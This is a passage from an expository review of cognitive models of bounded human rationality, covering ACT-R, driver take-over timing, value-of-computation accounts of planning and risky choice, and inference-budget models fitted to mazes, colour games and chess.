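With the default learning rate of $\alpha = 0.2$, a reward of 10 raises a rule's utility from 0 to 2. The probability of choosing each rule follows the same exponential formula as the Boltzmann model. With a typical noise setting, in which the formula divides utilities by $\sqrt{2}$, this reward raises the probability of choosing the rule over another with utility 0 from 50% to 80%.

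Memory works in a similar way. Each remembered item has an activation $A$, which is high if the person has used the item often and recently:

$$A = \ln \sum_j t_j^{-d},$$

where $t_j$ is the number of seconds since the $j$-th use and $d$ is the rate of decay, usually 0.5. The full equation adds a term for how well the item matches the current situation, and some random noise. The time to retrieve the item is

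$$T = F e^{-A},$$

where $F$ is a scaling constant in seconds. If the activation is below a threshold, the retrieval fails.

Suppose someone studied a map of the maze 100 seconds ago and checked the route to the far exit again 25 seconds ago and 4 seconds ago. The sum is $0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.8$, so the activation is $\ln 0.8 = -0.22$. With $F = 1$, retrieval takes 1.25 seconds. Using one rule to request the memory and another to act on it brings the total to 1.35 seconds.

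The map also showed a similar route that leads to a dead end. The person looked at this wrong route 100 seconds ago and again 16 seconds ago, so its activation is $\ln 0.35 = -1.05$. The exponential formula, with activations divided by a noise setting of 0.5, gives a 16% chance that the wrong route comes to mind. An hour later, the chance is 31%, and the activation of the right route has fallen to $-3.0$, so retrieving it would take 20 seconds. If the threshold is $-2$, the attempt fails after 7.4 seconds, and the person has to search the maze again or settle for the near exit.

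### Predicting when a driver can take over

Some cars drive themselves on motorways but need the driver to take over in situations they cannot handle. The driver may be reading, so the car has to give enough warning. No single warning time suits every take-over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, cites an analysis of 520 take-overs in which the average time drivers took ranged from 0.69 seconds in one study to 19.79 seconds in another.

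Scharfe-Scherf, Wiese and Russwinkel (2022), in *A Cognitive Model to Anticipate Variations of Situation Awareness and Attention*, built an ACT-R model of a driver on a three-lane carriageway. The simulated driver starts out doing another task and notices the take-over request because it stands out. The driver then moves both hands to the wheel, looks ahead, and brakes or accelerates. Next, the driver compares two glances at the car in front to judge whether the gap is shrinking. If it is, the driver decides to overtake on the left. If not, the driver checks whether the right-hand lane is free, and either moves into it or stays in the current lane. Before changing lane, the driver checks the mirror, looks over one shoulder, or does both. When several rules apply, the model selects one at random. The researchers used ACT-R's default parameters and did not fit any of them to human data.

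They compared the model with 20 people in a driving simulator. The six scenarios combined three manoeuvres with simple or complex traffic. Each person drove through each scenario three times, and the model ran through each one 60 times. The table gives the time in seconds from the request to the first decision, right or wrong, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Best manoeuvre | Traffic | Drivers | Model |
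|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | Simple | 5.06 (2.07) | 4.92 (0.50) |
| Move right | Complex | 5.34 (2.23) | 9.20 (1.40) |
| Follow | Simple | 5.09 (1.79) | 5.94 (0.42) |
| Follow | Complex | 5.11 (3.13) | 5.95 (0.43) |
| Move left | Simple | 4.84 (1.73) | 4.63 (0.76) |
| Move left | Complex | 5.69 (3.11) | 4.63 (0.72) |

Five of the model's six averages are within about a second of the human ones, which is impressive for a model with no fitted parameters. However, the drivers' averages hardly differ between scenarios. Predicting 5.2 seconds for every scenario would miss them by 0.2 seconds on average, while the model misses by 1.2. Nobody could have known to predict 5.2 seconds without testing drivers first, but the comparison shows that the model did not capture how traffic affects people. Its largest error comes from a slow car behind on the right, which the simulated driver keeps checking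 until the gap is safe.

The spread in decision times matters more for safety. In the complex car-following scenario, people took 1.5 to 23.5 seconds to decide, while the model's range was 5.3 to 7.1 seconds. A car that relied on the model would give its slowest drivers far too little warning.

The model's errors don't match the drivers' either. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists predicting specific failures, such as those caused by overload or inattention, as an advantage of cognitive architectures over neural networks. In this study the model made 42 wrong decisions in 360 runs and the drivers made 13. Most of the model's errors came from missing a vehicle or changing speed too much at the start, whereas the drivers mostly felt overwhelmed and braked hard.

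Scharfe and Russwinkel (2019), in *Towards a Cognitive Model of the Takeover in Highly Automated Driving*, tested an earlier version of the model against drivers on real roads near Stuttgart, in a car that a hidden co-driver controlled. They used videos of 14 drivers to build the model and videos of 14 others to test it. They timed when drivers glanced at the takeover request, interrupted their other task, put their hands on the wheel and glanced at the road. The median driver glanced at the road after 2.28 seconds, and the model did so after 1.02. They report a correlation of 0.95 between the model's times and the drivers' times, but this is weak evidence because it covers only four points that rise in order. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a correlation of 0.91 with the drivers' times.

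QN-ACTR, a version of ACT-R in which tasks queue for shared mental resources, gives a closer fit. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2019) used it in *Modeling Driver Take-Over Reaction Time and Emergency Response Time* to predict take-over times with visual and auditory side tasks to within about half a second, or 9%, again without fitting any parameter. The usual alternative is a regression on past take-overs. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) describes one based on 753 take-overs, with a typical error of 0.81 seconds. The two errors come from different situations, so comparing them does not show which method is better.

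Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) concluded in *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* that differences between drivers remain the main difficulty. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, address this by estimating a driver's limits during the take-over. They trained a simulated driver by reinforcement learning and gave it three human weaknesses: it misjudges distances, especially to distant cars; it overreacts to objects that approach fast; and it acts late on its decisions. As the real driver steers and brakes, the system tracks many estimates of each weakness and gives more weight to those that best reproduce the driver's latest actions. In a study with 41 drivers, it flagged more hazardous take-overs, and flagged them earlier, than versions with fixed parameters. The estimates also rose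 and fell with eye-tracking measures, which suggests they reflect something real about the driver. But the method needs the driver's first actions as data, so it helps a car decide whether to step in but not how early to warn the driver.

### What the modeller writes by hand

ACT-R supplies the timing of each step and the workings of memory. For the motorway model, Scharfe-Scherf and colleagues had to write the rest themselves:

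- the areas a driver might look at, how relevant each one is, and how quickly its relevance recovers after a glance
- a label for every object on the screen and a number for how much it stands out
- the production rules, from gripping the wheel to the different ways of checking for a car behind
- the grounds for choosing a manoeuvre, including the legal duty to keep right
- substitutes for what ACT-R lacks, such as a hand movement in place of a foot on the pedal.

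Much of this work is lost when the task changes. Memory should decay at the same rate at a junction as on a motorway, but rules about three lanes are no use at a junction, and a simulated driver with no matching rule does nothing. Smaller changes also cause problems. In the Stuttgart test, the model fitted worst for drivers who had been reading a newspaper or searching the back of the car, because ACT-R cannot simulate folding a newspaper or turning round.

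The same action can need a new model when people have more time for it. According to Tan and Zhang, in *A Computational Cognitive Model of Driver Response Time*, earlier architecture models covered emergencies, where drivers respond as fast as they can. When a car announces a motorway exit up to a minute ahead, drivers delay taking over, and they wait longer when they have more notice. Tan and Zhang split the response time into three parts: the time until the first look at the road, a period of switching between the road and the other task, and the final response. The switching period can be zero in an emergency. To predict its length, they had to add an account of how drivers judge urgency and how far they trust the car.

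An AI's help can cause a rule-based model of human behaviour to fail. For example, if the AI marks the far route on the floor of a maze, a model with rules only for tracing corridors will keep simulating a search because it has no rule for noticing marks.

### Adding language models

Language models can help write production rules. In *NL2CA*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) had 34 people drive through three virtual-reality scenarios, with about 70 runs per scenario, and interviewed them about their decisions. A language model translated the interviews into logical formulas, and the system turned those of the form "whenever this holds, do that" into production rules. It then adjusted each rule's utility until the simulated driver's decisions resembled those recorded from the participants. The table shows how often each driver completed the scenario successfully.

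| Scenario | People | Rules from interviews | Rules by experts | Interviews plus the language model's own additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 54% | 59% | 25% | 12% |
| Junction | 84% | 86% | 75% | 77% |
| Lane change | 86% | 91% | 96% | 64% |

The rules from interviews came closest to the human rate in every scenario, and on average their decisions matched people's best. Letting the language model fill gaps in the interviews made the results worse in all three scenarios, perhaps because the extra conditions stopped useful rules from firing. The simulated drivers matched people's timing less well. People took 16 seconds to get through the junction, while the interview-based driver took 7 and the expert-written one 10. Since the researchers tuned and tested the rules in the same three scenarios, it isn't clear how well they would work in others.

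Many agents built on language models now have memories and rules, but they don't imitate human timing. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compared ten older architectures with several dozen recent systems. In ACT-R, a memory's activation determines how long it takes to retrieve and also influences the choice of action. Fan and Lan didn't find this combination in any of the recent systems.

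Liu and Demberg (2026), in *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R*, use language models more narrowly, to set an ACT-R model's parameters. They study how people read remarks that seem too obvious to make, such as "Mary went to a restaurant. She ate there!" Some readers take this literally, and others infer that Mary doesn't usually eat at restaurants. The simulated reader starts with the literal meaning, lowers its utility because the remark would be pointless, and looks for an explanation until one fits or time runs out. The model therefore has an explicit rule for switching from a quick reading to a slower one, which the two-system account lacks.

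They set the time limit from each person's score on a reasoning test, and the appeal of the literal reading from other people's ratings of how usual the event is. They estimated each explanation's plausibility from its probability under a language model. These settings improved predictions for 193 people without any training on the task. Because the settings come from outside the behaviour being predicted, the model avoids the main weakness of a freely chosen default policy. The same kind of limit would explain the behaviour in the two mazes, since a person who stops after five steps finds the far exit in the open maze but gives up in the tangled one. But the limit depends only on the person, so they would still give up after five steps if the far exit were worth 100.

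## Weighing the benefit of more thought against its cost

Most people would search longer for an exit worth 100 than for one worth 10. A model can reproduce this if it weighs what a person stands to gain from further thought against the time and effort it takes. Solving a Rubik's cube involves a similar trade-off. A computer can solve any scrambled cube in 20 moves or fewer, but it has to look up the answer in an enormous table because the shortest solutions have very little pattern. The fastest human solvers combine memorised sequences and take around 50 moves. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that such methods suit a brain with fixed processing power, since they use more moves but far less computation.

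### What one more step of thought is worth

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave this comparison a precise form in 1991. Suppose a person has beliefs $b$ about what each option is worth. If they stop thinking now, the best they can do is take the option with the highest expected value. A step of thought $c$ would change their beliefs to some new $b'$, which they cannot know in advance. The value of computation is the expected improvement in the decision from taking that step, minus its cost:

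$$\text{VOC}(c, b) = \mathbb{E}_{b'}\left[V(b')\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid b] - \text{cost}(c).$$

Here $U(a)$ is the worth of option $a$, and $V(b')$ is the most the person can expect once they hold beliefs $b'$, allowing for any further thinking that is worth its cost. The person should take the step with the highest value, or act if no step has a positive value.

A meta-level decision process turns this into a decision problem of its own. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) sets it out, the states are beliefs, the actions are steps of thought, and a transition function describes how each step changes the beliefs. One further action, written $\bot$, is to stop thinking and act. The rewards are

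$$r(b, c) = -\text{cost}(c), \qquad r(b, \bot) = \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid b].$$

Thinking therefore earns nothing until the person stops, and then it pays only if it has led to a better choice.

In the maze, the person sees the near exit, worth 6, and believes an unexplored corridor has an even chance of leading to an exit worth 10. Assume that they won't enter the corridor until they have traced it by eye, that tracing it takes $n$ steps, each of which subtracts 0.4 from the payoff, and that they learn where it leads only at the last step. Stopping now yields 6. Tracing the corridor yields 10 half the time and 6 from the near exit the other half, an average of 8 before subtracting for the steps. The net value of the search is therefore $2 - 0.4n$.

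| Layout | Steps | Expected gain | Cost of search | Net value | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | Searches and takes the far exit |
| Tangled | 8 | 2 | 3.2 | −1.2 | Takes the near exit |

The search stops being worthwhile at five steps, so for these two mazes the model predicts the same choices as a fixed limit of five. Their predictions can differ when the reward or the effort of searching changes. If the far exit were worth 100, the expected gain would be 47 and the person would be willing to search for up to 117 steps. If a helper marked the route on the floor, tracing it would take almost no effort and the person would take the far exit in both mazes.

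The model also predicts how long the person hesitates, which depends on what they know about the maze. Someone who can see at a glance that the corridor is tangled will take the near exit at once. Someone who thinks it equally likely that the corridor takes two steps or eight should trace two steps, then give up if they haven't reached the end. This plan has a net value of 0.2, while tracing the corridor to the end whatever its length has a net value of zero.

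The value of computation is hard to calculate because it depends on everything the person might think about afterwards. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) points out that the value of exploring one branch of a plan depends on which other branches the planner will go on to explore. A common shortcut is to value each step as though the person had to act immediately after it. This fails in the maze because the first step along the corridor reveals nothing, so its one-step value is −0.4 in both layouts and the person would never search. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) also warns that the shortcut can fail when thinking pays off only after many steps.

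### Choosing between gambles

Experimenters cannot observe thinking directly, but they can hide the information a person needs and record what the person uncovers. Lieder, Krueger and Griffiths (2017), in *An automatic method for discovering rational heuristics for risky choice*, did this with Mouselab, a computer task that psychologists have long used to study decisions. Their experiment is the source of the finding, mentioned earlier, that people switch between rules of thumb. Each of 200 online participants played 20 games, choosing one of seven gambles in each game. A gamble's payoff depended on which of four outcomes occurred. Participants could see how likely each outcome was, but had to click on a cell of a grid to see what a gamble would pay for a given outcome. They could open as many of the 28 cells as they liked.

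The researchers varied the stakes of the games and how evenly probability was spread across the four outcomes, which they call dispersion. Payoffs ran from 1 to 25 cents in low-stakes games and from 1 cent to 9.99 dollars in high-stakes games. In half the games, one outcome had a probability of at least 0.85, while in the rest all four had probabilities between 0.1 and 0.4.

In the model, each click is a step of thought that reduces the simulated player's uncertainty about one gamble. If an outcome has probability $p$ and the payoffs have variance $\sigma^2$, opening its cell removes $p^2\sigma^2$ from the variance of the gamble's expected value. A click on an outcome with probability 0.9 removes 900 times as much variance as a click on one with probability 0.03, so the player has little reason to look at the other outcomes when one is much more likely than the rest.

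Lieder and colleagues could not compute the exact solution, so they approximated it by reinforcement learning, with 4,000 practice games at each level of stakes. Without being given any rules of thumb to choose from, the program arrived at three familiar strategies: choosing at random without looking at any payoffs, weighing all the payoffs, and take-the-best, which here means looking only at the payoffs for the most probable outcome. It also found a strategy that researchers had not described before, which combines take-the-best with satisficing. The player looks only at payoffs for the most probable outcome and stops at the first one that is good enough, about 15 cents in the low-stakes games.

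As the model predicted, people used simple rules more when one outcome dominated and looked at more payoffs when the stakes were high. They made 71% of their clicks on the most probable outcome when it dominated and 40% when it did not. They used the newly discovered mixture in about a tenth of games. The table compares how often the model and the participants used take-the-best and how often each chose without opening any cell.

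| Stakes | Dominant outcome | Take-the-best, model | Take-the-best, people | No clicks, model | No clicks, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | 100% | 45% | 0% | 11% |
| Low | No | 20% | 11% | 56% | 13% |
| High | Yes | 0% | 39% | 0% | 4% |
| High | No | 0% | 6% | 0% | 4% |

The sizes of the effects are much less convincing. At high stakes the model opened about 24 of the 28 cells and never used a simple rule, but people used take-the-best in 39% of the high-stakes games with a dominant outcome. Raising the stakes added 19.6 clicks per game in the model and only 3.4 in people. Lieder and colleagues suggest that an extra dollar may matter less to people as the amounts grow. They had set the cost of a click at about 3 cents because this roughly matched how much people clicked, so the model's average amount of searching was not a prediction.

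In *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022) removed that freedom by charging participants a fee for each click. They tested 2,368 people in 50 versions of the task, which combined two levels of stakes, five levels of dispersion and five fees. A program then grouped similar patterns of clicking. Four groups appeared in both the model's clicks and the people's: take-the-best, full weighing, the mixture from the earlier study, and an extended version of that mixture that then checks the second most probable outcome for the most promising gambles. As the model predicted, people shifted from the basic mixture to the extended one as the stakes rose, and used take-the-best more as one outcome became much more probable than the others.

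The fifth group contained only people. Unlike the model, they sometimes gambled without opening any cell, especially when the outcomes were about equally likely and the model would have used the extended mixture. In general, they gathered too little information for the fee they paid. This may be a failure to make the best use of their resources. But reading a number and working out what it means for a gamble also takes effort, and fewer clicks may be the right choice once that effort is added to the fee.

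### Planning a route

In the gambling task a person makes only one choice. Psychologists at Princeton and three other institutions extended the method to routes, where each move leads to further choices. Participants guided a spider through a web in three moves and collected the points hidden at each place it visited. Each place was worth −10, −5, 5 or 10 points, with equal probability. Before the spider moved, participants could click on places to reveal their points, with a three-second wait after each click. At first they could click only on places next to the start or next to a place they had already revealed. The web has eight possible routes but more than 2.7 billion possible sequences of clicks, so the route a person takes is weak evidence of how they planned it.

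The researchers compared the optimal strategy with 48 rules of thumb. Each rule combined one of three search orders (nearest places first, one whole route at a time, or the most promising route first) with some selection of four ways to cut the search short:

- stop when a route is good enough
- stop when the best route is far enough ahead of the next best
- abandon a route that looks bad
- ignore places beyond a certain distance.

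Not counting parameters for random error, the optimal model had one adjustable parameter, the cost of a click, while the rules of thumb had between three and nine. The researchers fitted each model to some of a person's rounds and tested it on the others, which guards against favouring a model just because it is flexible enough to fit almost any data.

In the first experiment, 95 people earned on average 0.92 points less per round than the best possible strategy would with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking. Of these people, 45 were best fit by the optimal model, 41 by a rule that follows the most promising route first, and 9 by other models. Following the most promising route is close to optimal in this web, so most participants planned well whichever model fit them best. They were less sensitive than the optimal model to how far the best route was ahead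 of the next.

The second experiment changed where the large gains and losses were. If they are all at the first step of each route, the best strategy is to check the first steps before looking further. If they are all at the end, it is better to follow one route to its end before starting another. People changed their order of search in both cases, as the optimal model predicted. No single rule of thumb could account for this, because each works well in one arrangement and poorly in the others. Across the four experiments, the optimal model predicted people's behaviour better than any of the rules in seven of eight environments. The exception was an environment in the second experiment where large rewards could appear anywhere.

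People departed most clearly from the optimal strategy in the third experiment, where they could click on any place at any time. They began at the ends of the routes when the largest rewards were there. But when rewards were spread evenly, 92% of their clicks went to a place whose predecessor they had already revealed, compared with 76% for the optimal strategy. They seem to prefer thinking about events in the order in which they would happen. Planning forwards was almost as good as the optimal strategy in that web. The same preference appeared in the fourth experiment, in which 93 people planned a road trip and typed in the names of cities to see hotel prices. The optimal model became the best predictor of their searches only when the researchers added a preference for planning forwards.

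These results support the model's account of how people search when their surroundings change, which matters for a helper whose actions will change those surroundings. But the tasks were small and involved no chance events, and every number stayed on the screen once a participant had revealed it. People planning in their heads must also remember the numbers, and they may plan much less well as a result.

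### Learning how much to plan

People are unlikely to solve a meta-level decision process each time they face a new task. *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (He, Jain and Lieder, 2022) tested whether people learn from experience how much planning is worthwhile. The study recruited 208 people for 35 rounds of a similar spider task. For some, the places held anything from −1,000 to 100 points, so planning could avoid a large loss. For others, they held between −6 and 6 points. Each click deducted either 1 or 5 points.

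| Range of rewards | Cost of a click | Average clicks per round | Trend over 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 | 5.58 | Rising |
| Large | 1 | 5.69 | Rising |
| Small | 5 | 0.64 | Falling |
| Small | 1 | 2.59 | Falling |

People learned to plan more where planning was worth more. The number of points deducted per click made no detectable difference when the rewards were large, which is reasonable because even 5 points is trivial beside a loss of 1,000.

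When rewards are small and each click costs 5 points, the best strategy is never to click. Revealing a place adds at most 2 points on average, because half the values are negative and the person can at best avoid them. People averaged 0.64 clicks, which is close to the best strategy, but the true average may be lower because He and colleagues excluded 15 people who never clicked. They reasoned that these people had not engaged in planning, but not clicking was the right choice in this condition.

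The researchers also fitted eight models of learning. For 137 of the 193 participants, the best-fitting model was one in which a person becomes more likely to reuse a way of planning after it has worked well, without first estimating the value of each step. Some people planned more over time when they should have planned less, or the reverse. In one condition, the fitted models suggested that these people were reacting too strongly to each result and overshooting, though the statistical evidence for this is weak.

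### Can a cost of thinking explain anything?

These experiments show that people respond sensibly to the costs and benefits of thought. Resource rationality is the stronger claim that they come close to the best possible balance between the two. To test this claim, a modeller has to assign a cost to each step of thought, and critics object that almost any behaviour can look optimal if the modeller is free to choose that cost.

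The maze shows how far this objection holds. If each step costs $k$, then $2 - 2k$ must be positive, because the person searches the open maze, and $2 - 8k$ must be negative, because they do not search the tangled one. Any $k$ between 0.25 and 1 fits both choices. A higher cost would fit someone who searched neither maze, and a lower one would fit someone who searched both, but no single cost fits a person who searches only the tangled maze. The model also predicts that if the far exit becomes worth 22, which raises the expected gain from searching to 8, anyone with a cost in that range will search the tangled maze. If the person still takes the near exit, the model is wrong, unless the modeller lets the cost change with the prize, in which case the model could fit anything.

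Lieder and Griffiths reply that a modeller must take the assumed costs and limits from independent evidence or test them. They agree that finding the right limits is a bottleneck for the whole approach. They welcome one critic's suggestion to borrow the limits from cognitive architectures such as ACT-R. They reject a proposal from others to express every limit as a cap on how much information a mental channel can carry, because a shortage of time is a different kind of limit from a small memory.

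They also say that assuming optimality is a way to search for good hypotheses about the mind, and that even successful predictions cannot prove that people are resource-rational. This is sensible, but it gives up the stronger claim that people are in fact resource-rational. A designer can use resource rationality to generate models of a person, but still has to check each one against what people do.

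The modeller also has to know which steps of thought people can take, and a model can easily leave some out, as the forward planners in the spider task show. Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, finds a similar problem in models where a person reaches a judgement by imagining a few random possibilities, each taking a fixed amount of effort. Drawing possibilities at random with the correct probabilities often takes as much computation as working out the exact answer, so the model may leave out most of the effort it is supposed to measure. A mind that can draw such samples could also use the same machinery for several other procedures, and the modeller needs a reason to prefer one of them.

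### The cost of deciding how to think

Deciding how much to think also takes thought. The spider's web has only 17 places, but a planner can be in more than four billion states of belief about it. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes a regress in which choosing the best steps of thought at one level requires a great deal of computation at the level above, and choosing that computation well requires still more. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* shows that deciding when to think is only moderately harder than the original planning problem, but still concludes that solving it exactly is impractical.

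Lieder and Griffiths accept this, and say that even a resource-rational person will sometimes be too impulsive and sometimes overthink. They judge a person's way of deciding how much to think by how well it works on average across the situations the person is adapted to. On this view, the individual mistakes that the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus had cited are weak evidence against resource rationality.

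The reply removes the regress but makes the claim harder to test, because the modeller must specify the situations as well as the costs. For instance, Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people are bad at memorising ten-digit numbers because memory evolved for finding one's way and dealing with other people. That may be true, but modellers could excuse many other failings with a similar explanation.

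Evidence about learning gives the reply firmer support. Besides the spider study, Lieder's *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* reports experiments in which people who at first thought too little or too much learned to adjust in the right direction. It is still unclear how people got so close to the optimum in the spider tasks. The obvious candidate, a shortcut that values each step as though it were the last, predicted their clicks poorly.

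### Errors that save no effort

If people make an error because they are saving effort, the error should shrink when thinking takes less effort or mistakes matter more. Anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to whatever number they had in mind beforehand, fits this pattern. Lieder explains it as a process that starts from that number and moves towards a better estimate in small adjustments. Enough adjustments would remove the influence of the starting point, but each one takes time, and the best balance between time and accuracy is reached after only a few. The model predicts a stronger bias when time matters more and a weaker one when accuracy matters more, and two experiments confirmed both predictions.

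Belief polarisation is much harder to explain in this way. In 1975 the psychologist Daniel Batson gave people who believed that Jesus was the Son of God a fake news article. The article said that letters had been found in which the New Testament's writers admitted that this was untrue. Those who thought the article was false did not change their beliefs. Those who accepted it became more convinced that Jesus was divine. A person who wanted to save effort could have ignored the article, but these people changed their beliefs in the opposite direction from the evidence.

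Lieder and Griffiths answer that other researchers have published rational models of belief polarisation. Such models can explain why somebody who distrusts the source of a report isn't persuaded by it, but Batson's believers changed their minds only if they thought the article was true. The reply works better for another example, an illusion in which a heavy box feels heavier alone than when lifted together with two light ones. Lieder and Griffiths show that this can happen if people judge weight from rough impressions of size and density, and adjust those impressions towards what is normal for such objects.

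One explanation is based on what people believe about the source and the other on what they expect of boxes, so neither depends on saving effort. An AI helper therefore needs to know which errors depend on how much effort thinking takes. Giving people more time should reduce anchoring, but there is no reason to expect it would have changed the minds of Batson's believers.

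## Search and strategic reasoning that stop early

When people save effort, they often start a sound procedure for finding the best option but stop before it finds it. The value of computation predicts where they ought to stop. A more modest approach estimates the stopping point from people's behaviour without explaining it. The modeller assumes a planning procedure and describes each person by an inference budget, the number of steps the procedure runs before it must give an answer.

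### Procedures that can stop at any step

Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, imagined a robot that has to identify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The time available for each object depends on the speed of the belt and on how many other objects need attention. The robot will sometimes run out of time, so a procedure that returns nothing until it finishes is a poor choice. Dean and Boddy coined the term "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that returns some answer whenever it stops and whose answers improve steadily as it runs. They also wanted the robot to be able to pause and resume with almost no overhead.

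A person searching the maze with two exits follows this kind of procedure if they remember the best exit found so far. In the tangled layout, their answer is the near exit for the first seven steps and the far exit from the eighth. In the open layout, their answer changes to the far exit at the second step.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, noticed that budgets take little computation to estimate, because a single run to the largest budget passes through all the smaller ones. A modeller can search the tangled maze once for eight steps and write down the answer after each. Eight separate runs would take 36 steps and give the same answers. For budgets up to 100, a single run takes 100 steps, while separate runs take 5,050. The saving requires that each stage of the search follow from the one before with a fixed amount of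 work and contain enough information to choose an action. Many standard methods meet these conditions, including the tree search in chess programs.

### Estimating goals and budgets together

A modeller usually knows neither how far people search nor what each outcome is worth to them. In the latent inference budget model, person or group $i$ draws a budget $b$ before each decision and acts on whatever the search has found after $b$ steps. Nobody observes the budget, so the probability of an action is a sum over all of them:

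$$P_i(a \mid s) = \sum_b p(b \mid \eta_i)\;\pi(a \mid s;\, R_\theta,\, b).$$

Here $\eta_i$ describes how often $i$ draws each budget, $R_\theta$ is a reward that everyone shares, and $\pi$ is the probability that somebody with that reward and budget takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The modeller then looks for the rewards and budgets that together make the observed actions most likely:

$$\max_{\theta,\,\eta}\; \sum_i \sum_{(s,a)} \log P_i(a \mid s).$$

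Suppose everyone prefers the far exit, and 60% of the population have a budget of 3 while 40% have a budget of 8. Both budgets cover the two steps in the open maze, so the model predicts that everyone takes the far exit there. In the tangled maze, only a budget of 8 is enough, so the model predicts that $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 1 = 40\%$ take it.

Suppose a modeller watches ten choices in each layout and sees exactly these proportions. The budget model gives the data a likelihood of $0.4^4 \times 0.6^6$, or about 0.0012. The Boltzmann model has to use one probability for both layouts, and its best fit, 70% with $\beta = 0.21$, makes the data about 240 times less likely. The budget model is also more useful to a helper, which could mark the first five steps of the far route so that only three remain, a number within everyone's budget.

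This inference depends heavily on the assumption that people share a reward. If they can want different things, a modeller who sees only tangled mazes cannot tell a budget of 3 from a preference for the near exit.

The model also draws a new budget for every decision. If the modeller fits a single distribution to the whole population, a person's repeated mistakes don't change the model's predictions about that person, just as in the Boltzmann model. Fitting a separate distribution to each person would solve this, but requires more data per person.

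### Mazes, colours and chess

Jacob and colleagues tested the model on mazes, chess and a colour task. The table shows how often it and a rival model gave the right answer. In the mazes and chess, the answer was the next move, and in the colour task it was the colour a speaker had in mind.

| Task | Separate budgets for each | Budget model | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mazes | Simulated agent | 44% | 20% |
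| Describing colours | Level of skill | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Describing colours | Level of difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Chess | Band of player ratings | 44.17% | 43.77% |
| Chess | Band of opponent ratings | 44.17% | 43.84% |
| Chess | Time format | 44.15% | 43.61% |

The budget model itself generated the maze data, so the large gain there is not evidence about people. Five simulated agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 walked through mazes with five exits. The fitted model recovered their budgets almost perfectly, while the rival Boltzmann model estimated much the same $\beta$ for all five. The test shows that the fitting method works when its assumptions are true.

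The colour task used 46,994 rounds of a game between human pairs. The speaker sees three colours and describes one so that the listener can pick it out. A literal speaker calls a purple patch "purple". If another patch is also purplish, a speaker who thinks about how the listener will interpret the word may say "blue" instead. Each extra step of the budget adds one more step of reasoning about the other person. A model with no such steps already got 83.3% right, which left little room for improvement.

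The inferred budgets suggest that the weakest players speak literally while stronger ones sometimes consider the listener, and that speakers consider the listener only in the hardest rounds. The second result is less convincing because the budget model grouped by difficulty predicted less accurately than the purely literal model.

In chess, the budget is the number of positions a player examines. The comparison model here was the tree search described earlier, with a fixed length and an estimated weight $c$ on common human moves, rather than a Boltzmann model. Imitation without any search predicted 42.06% of moves, and a search with a fixed budget of 100 predicted 43.64%. Estimating the budget instead of fixing it added about half a percentage point. Inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. The link with time is the most persuasive, because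 slower games allow more thought. The comparison model's weight $c$ showed similar but weaker trends.

The improvement on human data is under one percentage point, and the model's main benefit is a parameter with a clear meaning. The chess test also left out the hardest part of the problem, because the researchers learned the value of each position beforehand. They estimated rewards and budgets together only in the simulated mazes.

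### How far ahead people look

If budgets describe something real, they should grow as people get better at a task. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, using a two-player game where the goal is to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The game is simple to learn but has about 12 quadrillion possible positions.

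The simulated player scores a position by adding up a weight for each pattern it contains, such as three pieces in a row with a gap. It then looks ahead along the line of play that seems best for both sides, discards moves that look bad, and repeats. Random noise in the scores and a chance of overlooking any given pattern make its play more human. Planning depth is the length of the best line it has found when it stops.

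The model, fitted to each of 40 people, predicted 40.8% of their moves in games not used for fitting. It also predicted roughly where players looked and, less accurately, how long they took. Observers who knew the game could tell the model's moves from human ones only 55.4% of the time.

In the main experiment, 30 people played over five sessions and gained an average of 90 points on Elo, the rating scale used in chess. van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights, with a loss of about 7 from slightly worse judgement of positions. If a model's only limit is its search budget, longer search has to account for the whole improvement, but more than half of it seems to come from better attention. Planning depth also increased with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game, and so did the quality of their judgement of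 positions.

Another experiment limited each move to 5, 10 or 20 seconds. Estimated depth rose with the time limit, as it should if it measures how much people think. The players did not play better with more time, apparently because they overlooked more patterns at the longest limit. An assistant that gives people more time should not assume their choices will improve.

The estimates of four to six moves are higher than players report and earlier studies found. One reason is that the simulated player stops searching at random, often long after its choice has settled. People seem to stop more sensibly, and *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* links their thinking time to the value of further thought. When van Opheusden and colleagues added a rule that stops the search once the move is unlikely to change, the estimates fell, but the size of the drop depends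 on a threshold that can't be inferred from the moves alone. The method is therefore more reliable for comparing people than for measuring how many moves ahead any one of them looks.

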